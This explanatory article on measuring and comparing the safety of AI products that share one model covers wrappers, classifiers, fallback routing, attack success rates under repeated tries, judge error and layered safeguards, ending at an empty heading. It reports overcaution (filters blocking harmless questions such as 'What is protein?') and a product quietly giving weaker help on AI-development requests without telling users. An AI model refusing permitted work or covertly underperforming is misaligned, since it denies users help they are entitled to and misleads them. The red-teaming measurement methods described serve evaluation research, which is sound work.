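# Comparing the safety of different products built on the same AI model

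## How one model becomes several products

An AI language model consists of its weights, the billions of trained numbers used to continue a piece of text. Companies usually sell products built on the weights rather than the weights themselves. These products include chat apps, coding assistants, and paid connections (APIs) through which other companies' software can send requests. Several products can run on the same weights, in which case they share a model. A product's wrapper is everything it adds around the weights at run time, such as standing instructions, filters, and rules for switching to another model. A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of the weights, and a configuration is a snapshot together with one wrapper.

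The wrapper matters for safety because one configuration may refuse a request that another answers in full. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 run on the same underlying model, but only Fable has extra safety measures for biology and cybersecurity, according to the company's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four popular chatbots against the harms listed in a Canadian bill and concluded that the law should regulate the deployed product rather than the model.

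### One request through a full product

Suppose a user asks a chat app for a working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to attack a system, against a web server she says she maintains. She may want to protect the server or break into it. OpenAI and Anthropic each document some of the steps in handling such a request. A given product may lack some of these steps or run them in a different order.

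The protections a user gets can depend on their account, before they type anything. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the company estimates users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. An account that appears to belong to someone under 18 moves into a stricter version of the app, and an adult whom the system has misjudged can leave that version by providing a selfie or an identity document. The stricter version adds protections on subjects including self-harm, violence and eating disorders, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Anthropic restricts its consumer apps to adults, according to its *Child safety guidance for developers*.

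Safeguards can also depend on a user's past behaviour, so two people who send the same request to the same app on the same day may face different ones. Anthropic may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules, according to its *Our Approach to User Safety*. At OpenAI, a series of risky-looking requests can trigger extra checks on everything an account sends, and activity in Codex, the company's coding tool, can affect requests in ChatGPT.

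The request then goes through the input filter, a classifier (a smaller automated system that sorts text into categories) that can block it. On the Fable models, the filter checks everything the model is about to read, including stored memory, files and web search results. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger it, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns. A request for an exploit clearly falls within the cybersecurity category.

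Besides blocking, a filter can trigger a change to what the model reads. Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 5 tells the model to expect reminders or warnings "when a classifier fires or another condition is met", and lists a cyber warning among them. The user's question still reaches the model, but with added instructions that steer the answer towards caution. Another reminder, meant for long conversations, is added to the end of the user's message. Adding text this way is similar to rewriting but milder. In rewriting, a product automatically alters the request or the answer before passing it on.

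The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the product places before the user's message, usually where she can't see them. The one for Opus 5 in the Claude apps tells the model not to write malicious code, including exploits, even for a good reason, and lets it explain that claude.ai does not permit this "even for legitimate purposes". If the model followed that rule, it would refuse our user's request. For each current model, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search off. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that other chats use unpublished versions. The published text may therefore differ from the instructions the model had when it gave a particular answer.

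The model's weights are first used at this stage, when the model processes the instructions, reminders, earlier messages and request together and writes an answer, a partial answer or a refusal in its own words. An output filter can then check the answer and block it, sometimes halfway through a sentence. Products can also add to an answer. Steel and colleagues, for example, mention crisis-line numbers that appear when a conversation turns to self-harm.

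When a filter flags a request, many products now send it to a different model, a step known as fallback. In the Claude apps, flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable go to the less capable Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. The apps block attempts to extract Fable's hidden reasoning and don't send them to another model. After a fallback, users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays on that model unless they switch back. Users can turn off automatic switching, but the filter stays on, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation.

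Routing has not always been so visible. OpenAI began testing a safety router in September 2025. Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, said in a statement that the system worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic at first let Fable 5 give less effective help with some AI-development requests without telling the user. After an outcry in June 2026, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback, Willison reported.

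The user may get an exploit, a refusal, a notice that the request is blocked, or an answer from a different model. Fable generates only the first two.

### The same request through the API

A developer can also send the same sentence through Anthropic's API without adding any instructions. The app's system prompt and any later updates to it then don't apply, and nothing checks who the end user is unless the developer builds that step. Anthropic's filters still apply. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a filter is triggered, the developer's software receives a technically successful response with a stop reason of "refusal" and, usually, a category such as "cyber". If the filter acts before the model has produced anything, the response contains no text.

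The API falls back to a second model only if the developer has requested it. The developer can accept the fallback Anthropic recommends or name up to three models from a permitted list. After a fallback, the API may send the conversation's later turns directly to the second model for about an hour, so most of a long conversation intended to test Fable could end up testing Opus.

The API makes it easier to tell whether a filter or the model refused a request, because a filter's refusal carries its own stop reason, while the model's arrives as ordinary text (Anthropic, *Handle streaming refusals*). On a user's screen the two can look much alike, depending on how the product presents them.

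OpenAI may also hold back an answer to an API request while it runs further checks, or cut off an individual end user after a clear violation, according to its *Safety checks*. Even a "bare" API call therefore doesn't show the behaviour of the weights alone. Steel and colleagues call the API the closest observable proxy for the model's own behaviour, but add that the vendor chooses how few safeguards it has. Google's Gemini API still ran a child-safety classifier, while the other APIs they tested did not.

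Developers can put safety layers back. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a free moderation service, logins, limits on the length of inputs and outputs, and human review of answers before anyone uses them. A developer may adopt all of these or none.

| Layer | What it can do | Who controls it in the vendor's app | Who controls it in an outside developer's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and age checks | Exclude users or apply stricter rules | Vendor; an adult can correct a wrong age | Developer, though the vendor can cut off abusers |
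| Input and output filters | Block, delay or trigger another layer | Vendor | Vendor, plus any filter the developer adds |
| Rewriting and reminders | Alter the text or steer the answer | Vendor | Developer, for its own additions |
| System prompt | Steer the answer | Vendor; the user can add preferences | Developer |
| Weights | Answer, soften or refuse | Vendor | Vendor |
| Fallback | Reroute to another model | Vendor; the user can sometimes switch it off | Developer, within the vendor's limits |

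### Changes to the weights

The weights row differs from the others because a change there reaches every product that moves to the new snapshot. A training-time change is a safety measure that alters the weights themselves. For example, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. The chat app, the coding tool and the smallest outside start-up then all inherit the result, including its failures, whether or not they add anything of their own.

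Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes safety weaknesses, some of them in child safety, and says that Anthropic largely addressed them by updating the claude.ai system prompt and left training fixes for future releases. Users of the app benefited immediately. But changes to that prompt do not apply to the API, so an API product built on the same weights would presumably have kept the weaknesses unless its developer wrote similar instructions or a filter caught the request.

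Some safety measures involve both the model and the product built around it. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about serious warning signs in a user's earlier chats, and ChatGPT can use them in later ones. The notes are part of the product, but OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use such context more carefully. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses across multiple conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on the app's default model. That figure reflects the notes and the training together, so it doesn't show how much the notes would have achieved without the training.

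### Three rates

Studies of these products report three basic numbers. The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals an attacker achieves under stated rules and within a stated number of tries. The over-refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that the product refuses or blocks. For the first two, a person or another model, called the judge, decides whether an answer counts as harmful.

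Product A, an invented example, gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 harmful requests and refuses 5 of 100 acceptable ones, so its harmful-response rate is 10% and its over-refusal rate is 5%. If an attacker gets five tries at each of the 100 harmful goals, and each try has an independent 10% chance of success, the attacker fails at a given goal with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The attack success rate is then about 41%. Real tries are not independent, since attackers learn from refusals and some requests fail every time. Still, the same product can have a 10% harmful-response rate and a 41% attack success rate, so an attack success rate means little without the number of tries.

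Products B and C are built on the same weights as product A. Product B adds a filter that is good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Product C adds a filter that blocks four messages in five at random.

| Product | Harmful-response rate | Attack success rate, five tries | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no filter | 10% | 41% | 5% |
| B: accurate filter | 2% | 10% | 8% |
| C: random filter | 2% | 10% | 81% |

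B and C have the same harm rate, 2%, which is a fifth of A's, and only their over-refusal rates differ. C's filter doesn't detect harm. It lets through a fifth of everything, harmful or not, and C refuses 81 of 100 ordinary questions.

A filter that blocks more harmful requests can also block more harmless ones. Anthropic found that an early version of its classifiers resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless queries, a problem it says it later greatly reduced. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" was enough to move a conversation off Fable 5, though the same question got a normal response by the time the article appeared. Training can produce the same tradeoff. On one set of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused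 malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Steel and colleagues deliberately left over-refusal out of their evaluation. Their main figure is an attack success rate of 35%, meaning that 145 of 420 multi-turn attacks ended with the product generating the harmful content in full. They argue that competition already discourages over-caution, because users leave an over-cautious chatbot, but that no comparable pressure makes products safer. This is a reasonable argument for where a regulator should look first, but the attack success rate alone does not help anyone rank two products, because a chatbot that refused everything would get the best score.

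### Three questions

Even when people have all three rates, they tend to conflate the questions of which product is safer for its users, what the wrapper adds, and which layer is responsible.

To find out which product is safer for its users, a tester compares whole products as people use them, and these can run on different snapshots. Measuring what the wrapper adds requires testing the same snapshot with and without it, and meeting the other conditions of a fair comparison. Finding which layer is responsible for a difference requires changing one layer at a time.

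In the Canadian audit, attacks on ChatGPT succeeded in 62% of runs through the API and 38% through the app. The app did better against that attacker, which gives users some guidance on which of the two to prefer. But the app mostly served a smaller model than the one the auditors had reached through the API, and sometimes a stronger one, so they could not say whether the app's added safeguards or the change of model explained the gap. The audit therefore does not show that the safeguards lowered the success rate by 24 percentage points.

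It is hard to determine how much each layer contributes to safety, even when a tester can switch every layer on and off. Suppose product B's input filter would block 92 of the 100 harmful requests by itself, while the model would refuse 90 by itself. If the filter runs first, 8 requests reach the model, which refuses 6 and answers 2. A log of the test would show 92 requests stopped by the filter and 6 by the model. But the filter prevented only 8 harmful answers, because without it the model would have refused 90 of the requests and answered 10.

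## When two harm rates can be compared

A gap between two harm rates can be meaningless for several reasons, including a change of model like the one that complicated the Canadian audit's comparison of ChatGPT's app and API. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. The two rates sometimes measure different things, or measure the same thing badly.

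### What a rate estimates

The argument comes from clinical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the people in the trial. Calling the new treatment better is a claim about future patients, and it uses the figures to estimate what would happen to them. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would be unfair. Enrolling more patients wouldn't help, because it would only give more precise estimates of two mismatched quantities.

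A harm rate is also an estimate, and what it estimates depends on the threat model, which sets out what counts as a harmful answer, what the attackers are after, and what they have to work with, such as the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison: it must make sense to compare the underlying quantities (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). A tester who defined a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus" could count such answers without error, but the resulting rate would be useless.

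Neither condition requires identical procedures. A tester may have to type requests into an app by hand and send them to an API with a script, and the two rates can still estimate the same thing. Identical procedures also don't guarantee a fair comparison, because a developer may have trained one product on the test questions.

Two products' harm rates can be compared only if the tester chose the requests in the same way for both. For example, a children's homework helper and a coding assistant might run on the same model snapshot. If the tester samples requests from each product's own users, the rates show where more harm occurs, but part of the gap will come from who the users are. If the tester sends the same set of requests to both products, the rates show how the two wrappers handle that set. Either method is reasonable, although the choice of test items raises problems of its own.

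### Counting tries

The most common mismatch is in the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two attacks on one model, in which a new method succeeded on 89% of goals and an established one on 31%. The new method collected 392 answers for each goal, and an automatic scorer picked the most promising one for judging. The established method collected one answer per goal.

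The sum behind product A's five-try rate works for any number of tries. With K independent tries that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, that comes to about 98%. A product that withholds the harmful answer 99 times in 100 would therefore count as broken on almost every goal. To measure the effect of extra tries alone, the team sent a small Llama 2 chat model plain harmful requests, with no attack, and drew 50 answers to each at a high temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are). At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the attack's design adds little beyond the extra tries.

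The average harm rate on a single try doesn't determine the rate over several tries. Product A's rate climbed over five tries because every goal had the same one-in-ten chance of a harmful answer on each try. A product that always gave a harmful answer on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest would also score 10% on a single try, but its rate would still be 10% after five. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) works out the general case, in which the chance of a harmful answer varies from prompt to prompt.

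Temperature can produce this kind of difference between products. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature on a larger Llama 2 chat model, the single-try rate stayed near 20% over most of the range, but more prompts went from practically no chance of a harmful answer to a small chance, so the rate over 49 tries rose. Since the wrapper sets the temperature, two products on the same snapshot could have the same single-try rate but different rates when an attacker tries repeatedly.

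*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's harm rate, and its ranking against other models, can depend on how many answers are sampled per request. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without any attack. When they took only the single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they took 10,000 random answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of requests on Llama and 63.9% on Qwen. Llama looked safer than Qwen with fewer than about 1,000 random answers per request, and less safe with more.

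Some of that rise may come from errors by the automatic judge, which scored more than three million answers per model. False alarms accumulate over repeated tries, just as real successes do. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, independently each time, would report at least one false success about a third of the time in 392 tries, and almost always in 10,000. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic judges against human labels, found this kind of inflation in practice, especially for attacks that sample many answers.

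How many tries a test should allow depends on whom the tester is worried about. The single-try rate suits an operator whose users mostly ask once, because multiplying it by the number of requests gives the expected number of harmful answers (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026). At a rate of 0.1%, a million harmful requests would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. For a patient attacker, the test should allow many tries. But if one product suspends accounts after a few flagged requests and the other doesn't, giving both the same 392 tries would ignore the protection that suspensions provide. It would be fairer to give the attacker the same time and money against each product.

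Two harm rates measured under different conditions can still be compared if the difference favors the product with the higher rate. Suppose attackers succeed on 20% of goals against one product within 50 tries at each goal, and on 35% against another in a single try, with the same goals and a reliable judge. The first product's single-try rate can't exceed 20%, so the second product is worse on a single try.

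### The judge's mistakes

Testers don't observe the true rate. They observe a judge's verdicts, and a judge both misses harmful answers and flags harmless ones. Let a be the true share of harmful answers. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags. Harmful answers then contribute TPR × a to the measured rate, and harmless ones contribute FPR × (1 − a), so that

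expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to build an example in which two equally harmful systems get different scores from the same judge.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers flagged (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers flagged (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

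For system X the sum is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46, and for system Y it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so readers given only its accuracy couldn't tell that its errors cause the whole 14-point gap.

If the judge makes the same mistakes at the same rates on both products, it won't create a false difference between them, but it will shrink a real one. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, and the products' true harm rates are 10% and 2%. The measured rates are then 13.5% and 6.7%. A fivefold difference looks like a twofold one, and nearly three-quarters of the safer product's measured harm is false alarms. Both effects grow as the products get safer.

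The judge is unlikely to have equal error rates on two products with different wrappers, because wrappers can change the length and style of the text it grades even where the harmful content stays the same. For example, a system prompt may specify short answers or a warm tone, and a product may append warnings or crisis-line numbers.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. A person who relabelled the rewritten answers agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, but the automated judges were less consistent. One widely used judge, from the HarmBench test suite, missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. It also wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless originals and 14% of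 the harmless stories. In total, it flagged 55 of the 100 originals and 39 of the 100 stories. Measured by this judge, a product that only made the model answer in the style of a story would have appeared to cut harm by more than a quarter.

The sample is small (a change of 0.24 in the miss rate is 12 answers out of 50), and the effect doesn't appear in every case. Bullet points made little difference to any of the four judges, and LLaMA Guard 3 missed no more harmful answers in story form than in their original form, though it raised more false alarms. A tester can't know whether style affects a judge's accuracy without checking the judge on each product's own answers.

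Chouldechova and colleagues also point to an earlier finding that measured attack success falls as the model's answers get longer. Extra text at the end seems unlikely to make a harmful answer harmless, and they suspect the judge is responsible for the drop. They also cite results by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion in which the choice of judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. Under a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

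Judges seem to agree much more about refusals than about harm. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), two judges from different model families scored the same answers from 21 open models. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated almost perfectly across models (r = 0.990), while their rates of harmful compliance correlated only weakly (r = 0.356). Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 0.11% of the time according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. The harm correlation may be low partly because many of the models had harm rates close to zero, and correlations over a narrow range are fragile. But the disagreements clustered in answers with disclaimers, indirect help or a safety preamble, where the score depends on how much help counts as too much. Safety wrappers tend to produce answers like these.

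*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports human labels for 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By its count, people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them. Other judges' accuracy on these answers varied with the attack and with the model that had written the answer, and on average it was little better than chance. A judge had already flagged all these answers, and many came from attacks that draw thousands of samples, so the result doesn't show that judges are this inaccurate on ordinary refusals. Still, a tester can infer little about a judge's error rates on one product from its error rates on another.

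Where a tester knows the error rates, algebra can undo the bias. Solving the formula for a gives

a = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

The corrected harm rate is (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for system X and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for system Y, so the false gap disappears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, together with an interval that reflects the uncertainty in the error rates. To estimate those rates, people have to label a sample of answers, and to compare products they need a sample from each.

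The correction is unreliable when the judge is poor. Its variance grows with 1 ÷ (TPR − FPR)², as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes, so a judge that flags harmful answers only 20 points more often than harmless ones multiplies the variance by 25. The correction also can't show whether a product scored "0% harmful" is very safe or was scored by a very bad judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that missed most of the faults in live customer conversations, concludes that a measured rate of 0% from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate without human labels.

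### Using the same requests twice

Two harm rates can differ by chance even when they measure the same quantity and the judge is good. For example, if a tester sends the same 200 harmful requests to a coding assistant and a chat app that run on the same model snapshot, one product may show a higher rate just by chance.

| | Chat app: harmful | Chat app: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant: harmful | 25 | 12 |
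| Coding assistant: not harmful | 3 | 160 |

The coding assistant gives 37 harmful answers (18.5%) and the chat app gives 28 (14%). A standard test that treats these as results from two unrelated sets of requests gives a p-value of about 0.22. If the products were equally safe, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 22% of the time, so most researchers would not take the gap as evidence that one product is safer.

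That test ignores the fact that both products received the same requests. Their results matched on 185 requests, so only the 15 on which they differed provide evidence about which product is safer. If the products were equally safe, each of these 15 would be as likely to go against one product as the other. There would then be 32,768 equally likely sequences of results, of which 576 go against the chat app three times or fewer. Doubling that, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives 1,152 ÷ 32,768, or about 0.035. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which derives from a 1947 paper, and it makes the difference look much less like luck than the previous test did. An approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.8 to 8.2 percentage points, so the difference is probably real but could be trivial.

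In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a version of the test to check whether a more efficient way of running a model has made it worse. They calculate that, with numbers typical of their field, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. They test only for deterioration, which halves the p-value when the result falls in the expected direction. A tester comparing two products can do the same only if they name the product they suspect is worse before seeing the results.

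Kübler and colleagues also warn against reading too much into individual disagreements. The same model can answer the same request differently on different hardware, or alongside different requests in a batch, even with randomness switched off. Some of the 15 disagreements would probably have appeared if the tester had run one product twice. This noise should favor neither product, so the evidence for a real difference is how unevenly the disagreements split between the two.

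The test assumes that the pairs are independent. Sending forty requests five times each doesn't produce 200 independent pairs, a limitation that *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) acknowledges in its own use of the method. The test also needs enough requests on which the products differ. If they differ on only five, the p-value can't fall below 0.06, even if the same product does worse on all five. Two well-protected products may differ on fewer than five requests out of 200. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons between compressed and full-precision versions of a model are routinely too small to detect the differences at stake, and comparisons of rare harms have the same problem.

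Pairing also doesn't protect against a bad judge. Suppose the chat app also gave harmful answers to nine of the 12 requests where the judge marked only the coding assistant's answer as harmful, and the judge missed them because of the app's chattier style. The true split would be three against three, so the judge's errors would explain the whole result. The judge would have missed nine of the app's 37 harmful answers, or 24%, which is no more than the rise in the miss rate that Eiras and colleagues got by turning answers into stories.

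### When layers combine

Suppose a model writes a harmful draft in reply to 10% of harmful requests, and an output filter misses 5% of those drafts. Users then receive harmful answers to 0.5% of the requests:

harm delivered = rate of harmful drafts × share the filter misses.

The formula is exact if the filter's miss rate is the rate for this particular model's drafts. It goes wrong when the miss rate was measured on another model's drafts. If the developer retrains the model and harmful drafts fall from 10% to 2%, the old miss rate of 5% gives a delivered harm rate of 0.1%. But the training may have removed the blatant cases and left the subtle ones, which are harder for the filter to catch. If the filter misses 20% of those, the delivered harm rate is 0.4%. That is only one-fifth lower than the 0.5% before retraining, even though harmful drafts fell by four-fifths.

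| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 10% | 0.5% |
| Extra safety training | 2% | 0.4% |

The training lowers the harm rate by 8 percentage points without the filter and by 0.1 points with it. The filter lowers the rate by 9.5 points on the original model and by 1.6 points on the retrained one. A tester who changed one thing at a time would not measure the retrained model with the filter, and would have to estimate its harm rate. Multiplying the separate effects gives 0.1%, a quarter of the actual rate.

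The remedy is a factorial design, in which the tester switches each layer on and off in every combination and sends the same requests to each configuration. Two layers need four configurations, three need eight and five need 32. If a layer is a change made in training, switching it off means using a second snapshot of the model that differs only in that training. Statisticians call the difference between the layers' combined effect and the sum of their separate effects an interaction.

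*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the system prompt and the user request interacted strongly. The experiment gave Gemini 3 Flash a neutral or security-minded version of each, in all four combinations, and measured recall, the share of the cases it should have caught that it did catch. Recall was 52.8% when both were neutral, 67.4% when only the request was security-minded, 98.5% when only the system prompt was, and 85.7% when both were. Adding the two separate gains to the neutral result would give 113%, so the combination had to fall short of that sum. But the 100% ceiling doesn't explain why the combination did worse than the security-minded system prompt alone.

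Filters and refusals can also fail together, because some requests are hard for every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two layers that face the same inputs. If attacks get past one layer with probability p₁ and past the other with probability p₂, and the failures have correlation ρ, then the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

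If a model would answer 10% of harmful requests and a filter would miss 5% of all harmful requests, 0.5% get through when the two failures are uncorrelated, but 1.8% get through with a modest correlation of 0.2. In the correlated case, the filter still misses only 5% of harmful requests overall, but it misses 18% of those the model would answer. Buying the filter from another company may not reduce this correlation much. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier evidence that when models from two vendors both err on a case, they usually make the same error.

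Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards around two older open models. Where the data were precise enough to tell, combining separate measurements of each layer underestimated the harm that the full stack let through. The same method predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of acceptable requests, but it refused 83%. A layer's strength also depended on the attacker. One classifier cut attack success from 74% to 3% against one automated attacker, but a different attacker with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19% of the time. Even the correlation formula covers only layers that see identical inputs, whereas a real attacker adapts to the whole product. They therefore treat an attack on the assembled product as a separate measurement that can't be replaced by calculations from the product's parts.

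Testing every combination of safety settings takes many runs, and the results can mislead if each run uses few prompts. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tested 48 configurations of one frozen model, combining four safety instructions, each on or off, with three filter modes. With 50 prompts per test set, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, as large as many of the differences between configurations. The same classifier was also used both to filter answers and to judge them. In the "mild" mode, the filter replaced every answer it scored as probably harmful with a stock refusal, yet the measured success rate for malware requests fell only from 48% to 44%. The most likely explanation is that the classifier, which reads the request along with the answer, counted many of the stock refusals as harmful.

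Abdulkadir could fill in all 48 cells because he controlled both the model and the filter. Someone testing a commercial chat app from outside can usually fill in only one, and perhaps a second through the API if the vendor serves the same model snapshot there.

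## Shared test sets and the scoring of blocked answers

Someone who can't switch a product's safeguards on and off can still send the same harmful requests to several products. Researchers publish sets of requests for this purpose, usually with a rubric for scoring the answers. A shared set gives every product the same questions, and the marking is also the same if everyone uses the same judge. The model snapshot, system prompt, temperature and number of tries can still differ. Testers still have to decide how to score a product when a filter blocks the request and leaves no answer to mark.

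Many current tests reuse items or rubrics from three older sets. HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours and includes the automated judge that missed so many harmful answers written as stories. StrongREJECT (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) has 313 forbidden questions. Its rubric scores whether the model refused and, if it didn't, how specific and convincing the answer was, so a willing but useless answer scores low. Steel and colleagues used StrongREJECT in their Canadian audit. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal with 250 safe questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

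### How AIR-BENCH Live works

Test sets go out of date as developers train models to refuse familiar requests and governments start to regulate new harms. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Naphade and colleagues (2026) try to keep a test set current by automating most of the work. They start from AIR-BENCH 2024, a set of English prompts sorted into 314 narrow risk categories drawn from laws and company policies.

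A program searches 16 government and policy sources for new rules, and a language model extracts the clauses that describe harms a chatbot could be tested for. After a human review, other models match each clause to an existing category or propose a new one. The current version adds 21 categories, including the theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks, based on 31 clauses from seven jurisdictions.

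For each category, old or new, a model then writes eight candidate prompts in the styles of randomly chosen fictional people. A larger model criticises the prompts, and the first model revises them. A person can pick the best five; otherwise, the pipeline keeps the first five. The pipeline also makes a version of each prompt that appeals to authority, and translates everything into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

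The team tested 14 models on two prompts per category, one plain and one with the appeal to authority, in all four languages. With 335 categories, that makes 335 × 2 × 4 = 2,680 prompts per model. A single judge, GPT-5.4-mini, gave each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. A model's safety score is the mean of these scores.

A model that gives an evasive half-answer to every request has a mean score of 0.5, and so does one that refuses half the requests and complies fully with the rest. The first might never give a user anything dangerous, so subtracting this mean from one doesn't give the harmful-response rate.

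The team also ran the old 2024 prompts past the same judge, which makes it possible to see what refreshing the set did. These are some of the scores on English prompts:

| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.63 |
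| DeepSeek R1 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Kimi K2 beats Grok 4.3 on the old prompts and loses to it on the new ones. Perhaps Kimi's developers had trained it on prompts like the old ones, or perhaps the new wording suits Grok. Either way, scores from different editions of the test set can't be compared.

Scores can differ even when two evaluations use the same edition of a test set, with the same prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) listed Stanford's results on AIR-BENCH, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.74 and DeepSeek R1 at 0.48. Naphade and colleagues reran the 2024 prompts and got 0.68 for Gemini and 0.59 for R1, a gap of 0.09 instead of 0.26. The judge, the settings or the exact version of R1 may have differed.

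### Two perfect scores

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 in every category. According to Naphade and colleagues, moderation in the two companies' APIs blocked every attack prompt before the model ran, so these scores do not measure the models themselves. The other 12 models were scored on their own behaviour, with scores across the four languages ranging from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

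The table can therefore support a few rankings. Haiku 4.5 refused these prompts far more often than Mistral Large did, and noise could not plausibly explain a gap of 0.72. But if the 670 English prompts are the independent items and the rest are translations of them, a difference of less than about 0.05 between two models could be chance, unless a paired analysis shows otherwise. The difference between DeepSeek V3.2 (0.52) and DeepSeek R1 (0.48) is that small.

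But the table can't rank GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 as models, because it contains no answers from either. It gives no reason to think that the weights of Opus 4.8 are safer than those of Haiku 4.5, and the 1.00 score would be no use to a developer who reached Opus through a route with different filters. The table is more useful as a measure of the two API products, since a blocked request did no harm, whatever blocked it. The two products tie for the top score, though, so the table doesn't show any difference between them.

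It is also rather hard to believe that the perfect scores reflect ordinary use. The prompts cover academic dishonesty, offensive language and advice in regulated industries, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. A filter would have to be extremely broad to catch all of them in four languages. In the Claude apps, Anthropic uses Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity requests that its filters have flagged on Fable, which would make little sense if such requests never reached Opus.

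Another possible explanation is that the scores describe how the API treats a suspected attacker. Both companies can tighten their checks on an account that repeatedly sends risky requests, and a benchmark run consists of thousands of risky requests from one account. Some of the blocks might also have been technical errors, but Naphade and colleagues don't explain how they identified a block, so it's impossible to tell. They acknowledge that the filters may also reject harmless requests, which they didn't test.

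### Recording what happened to each request

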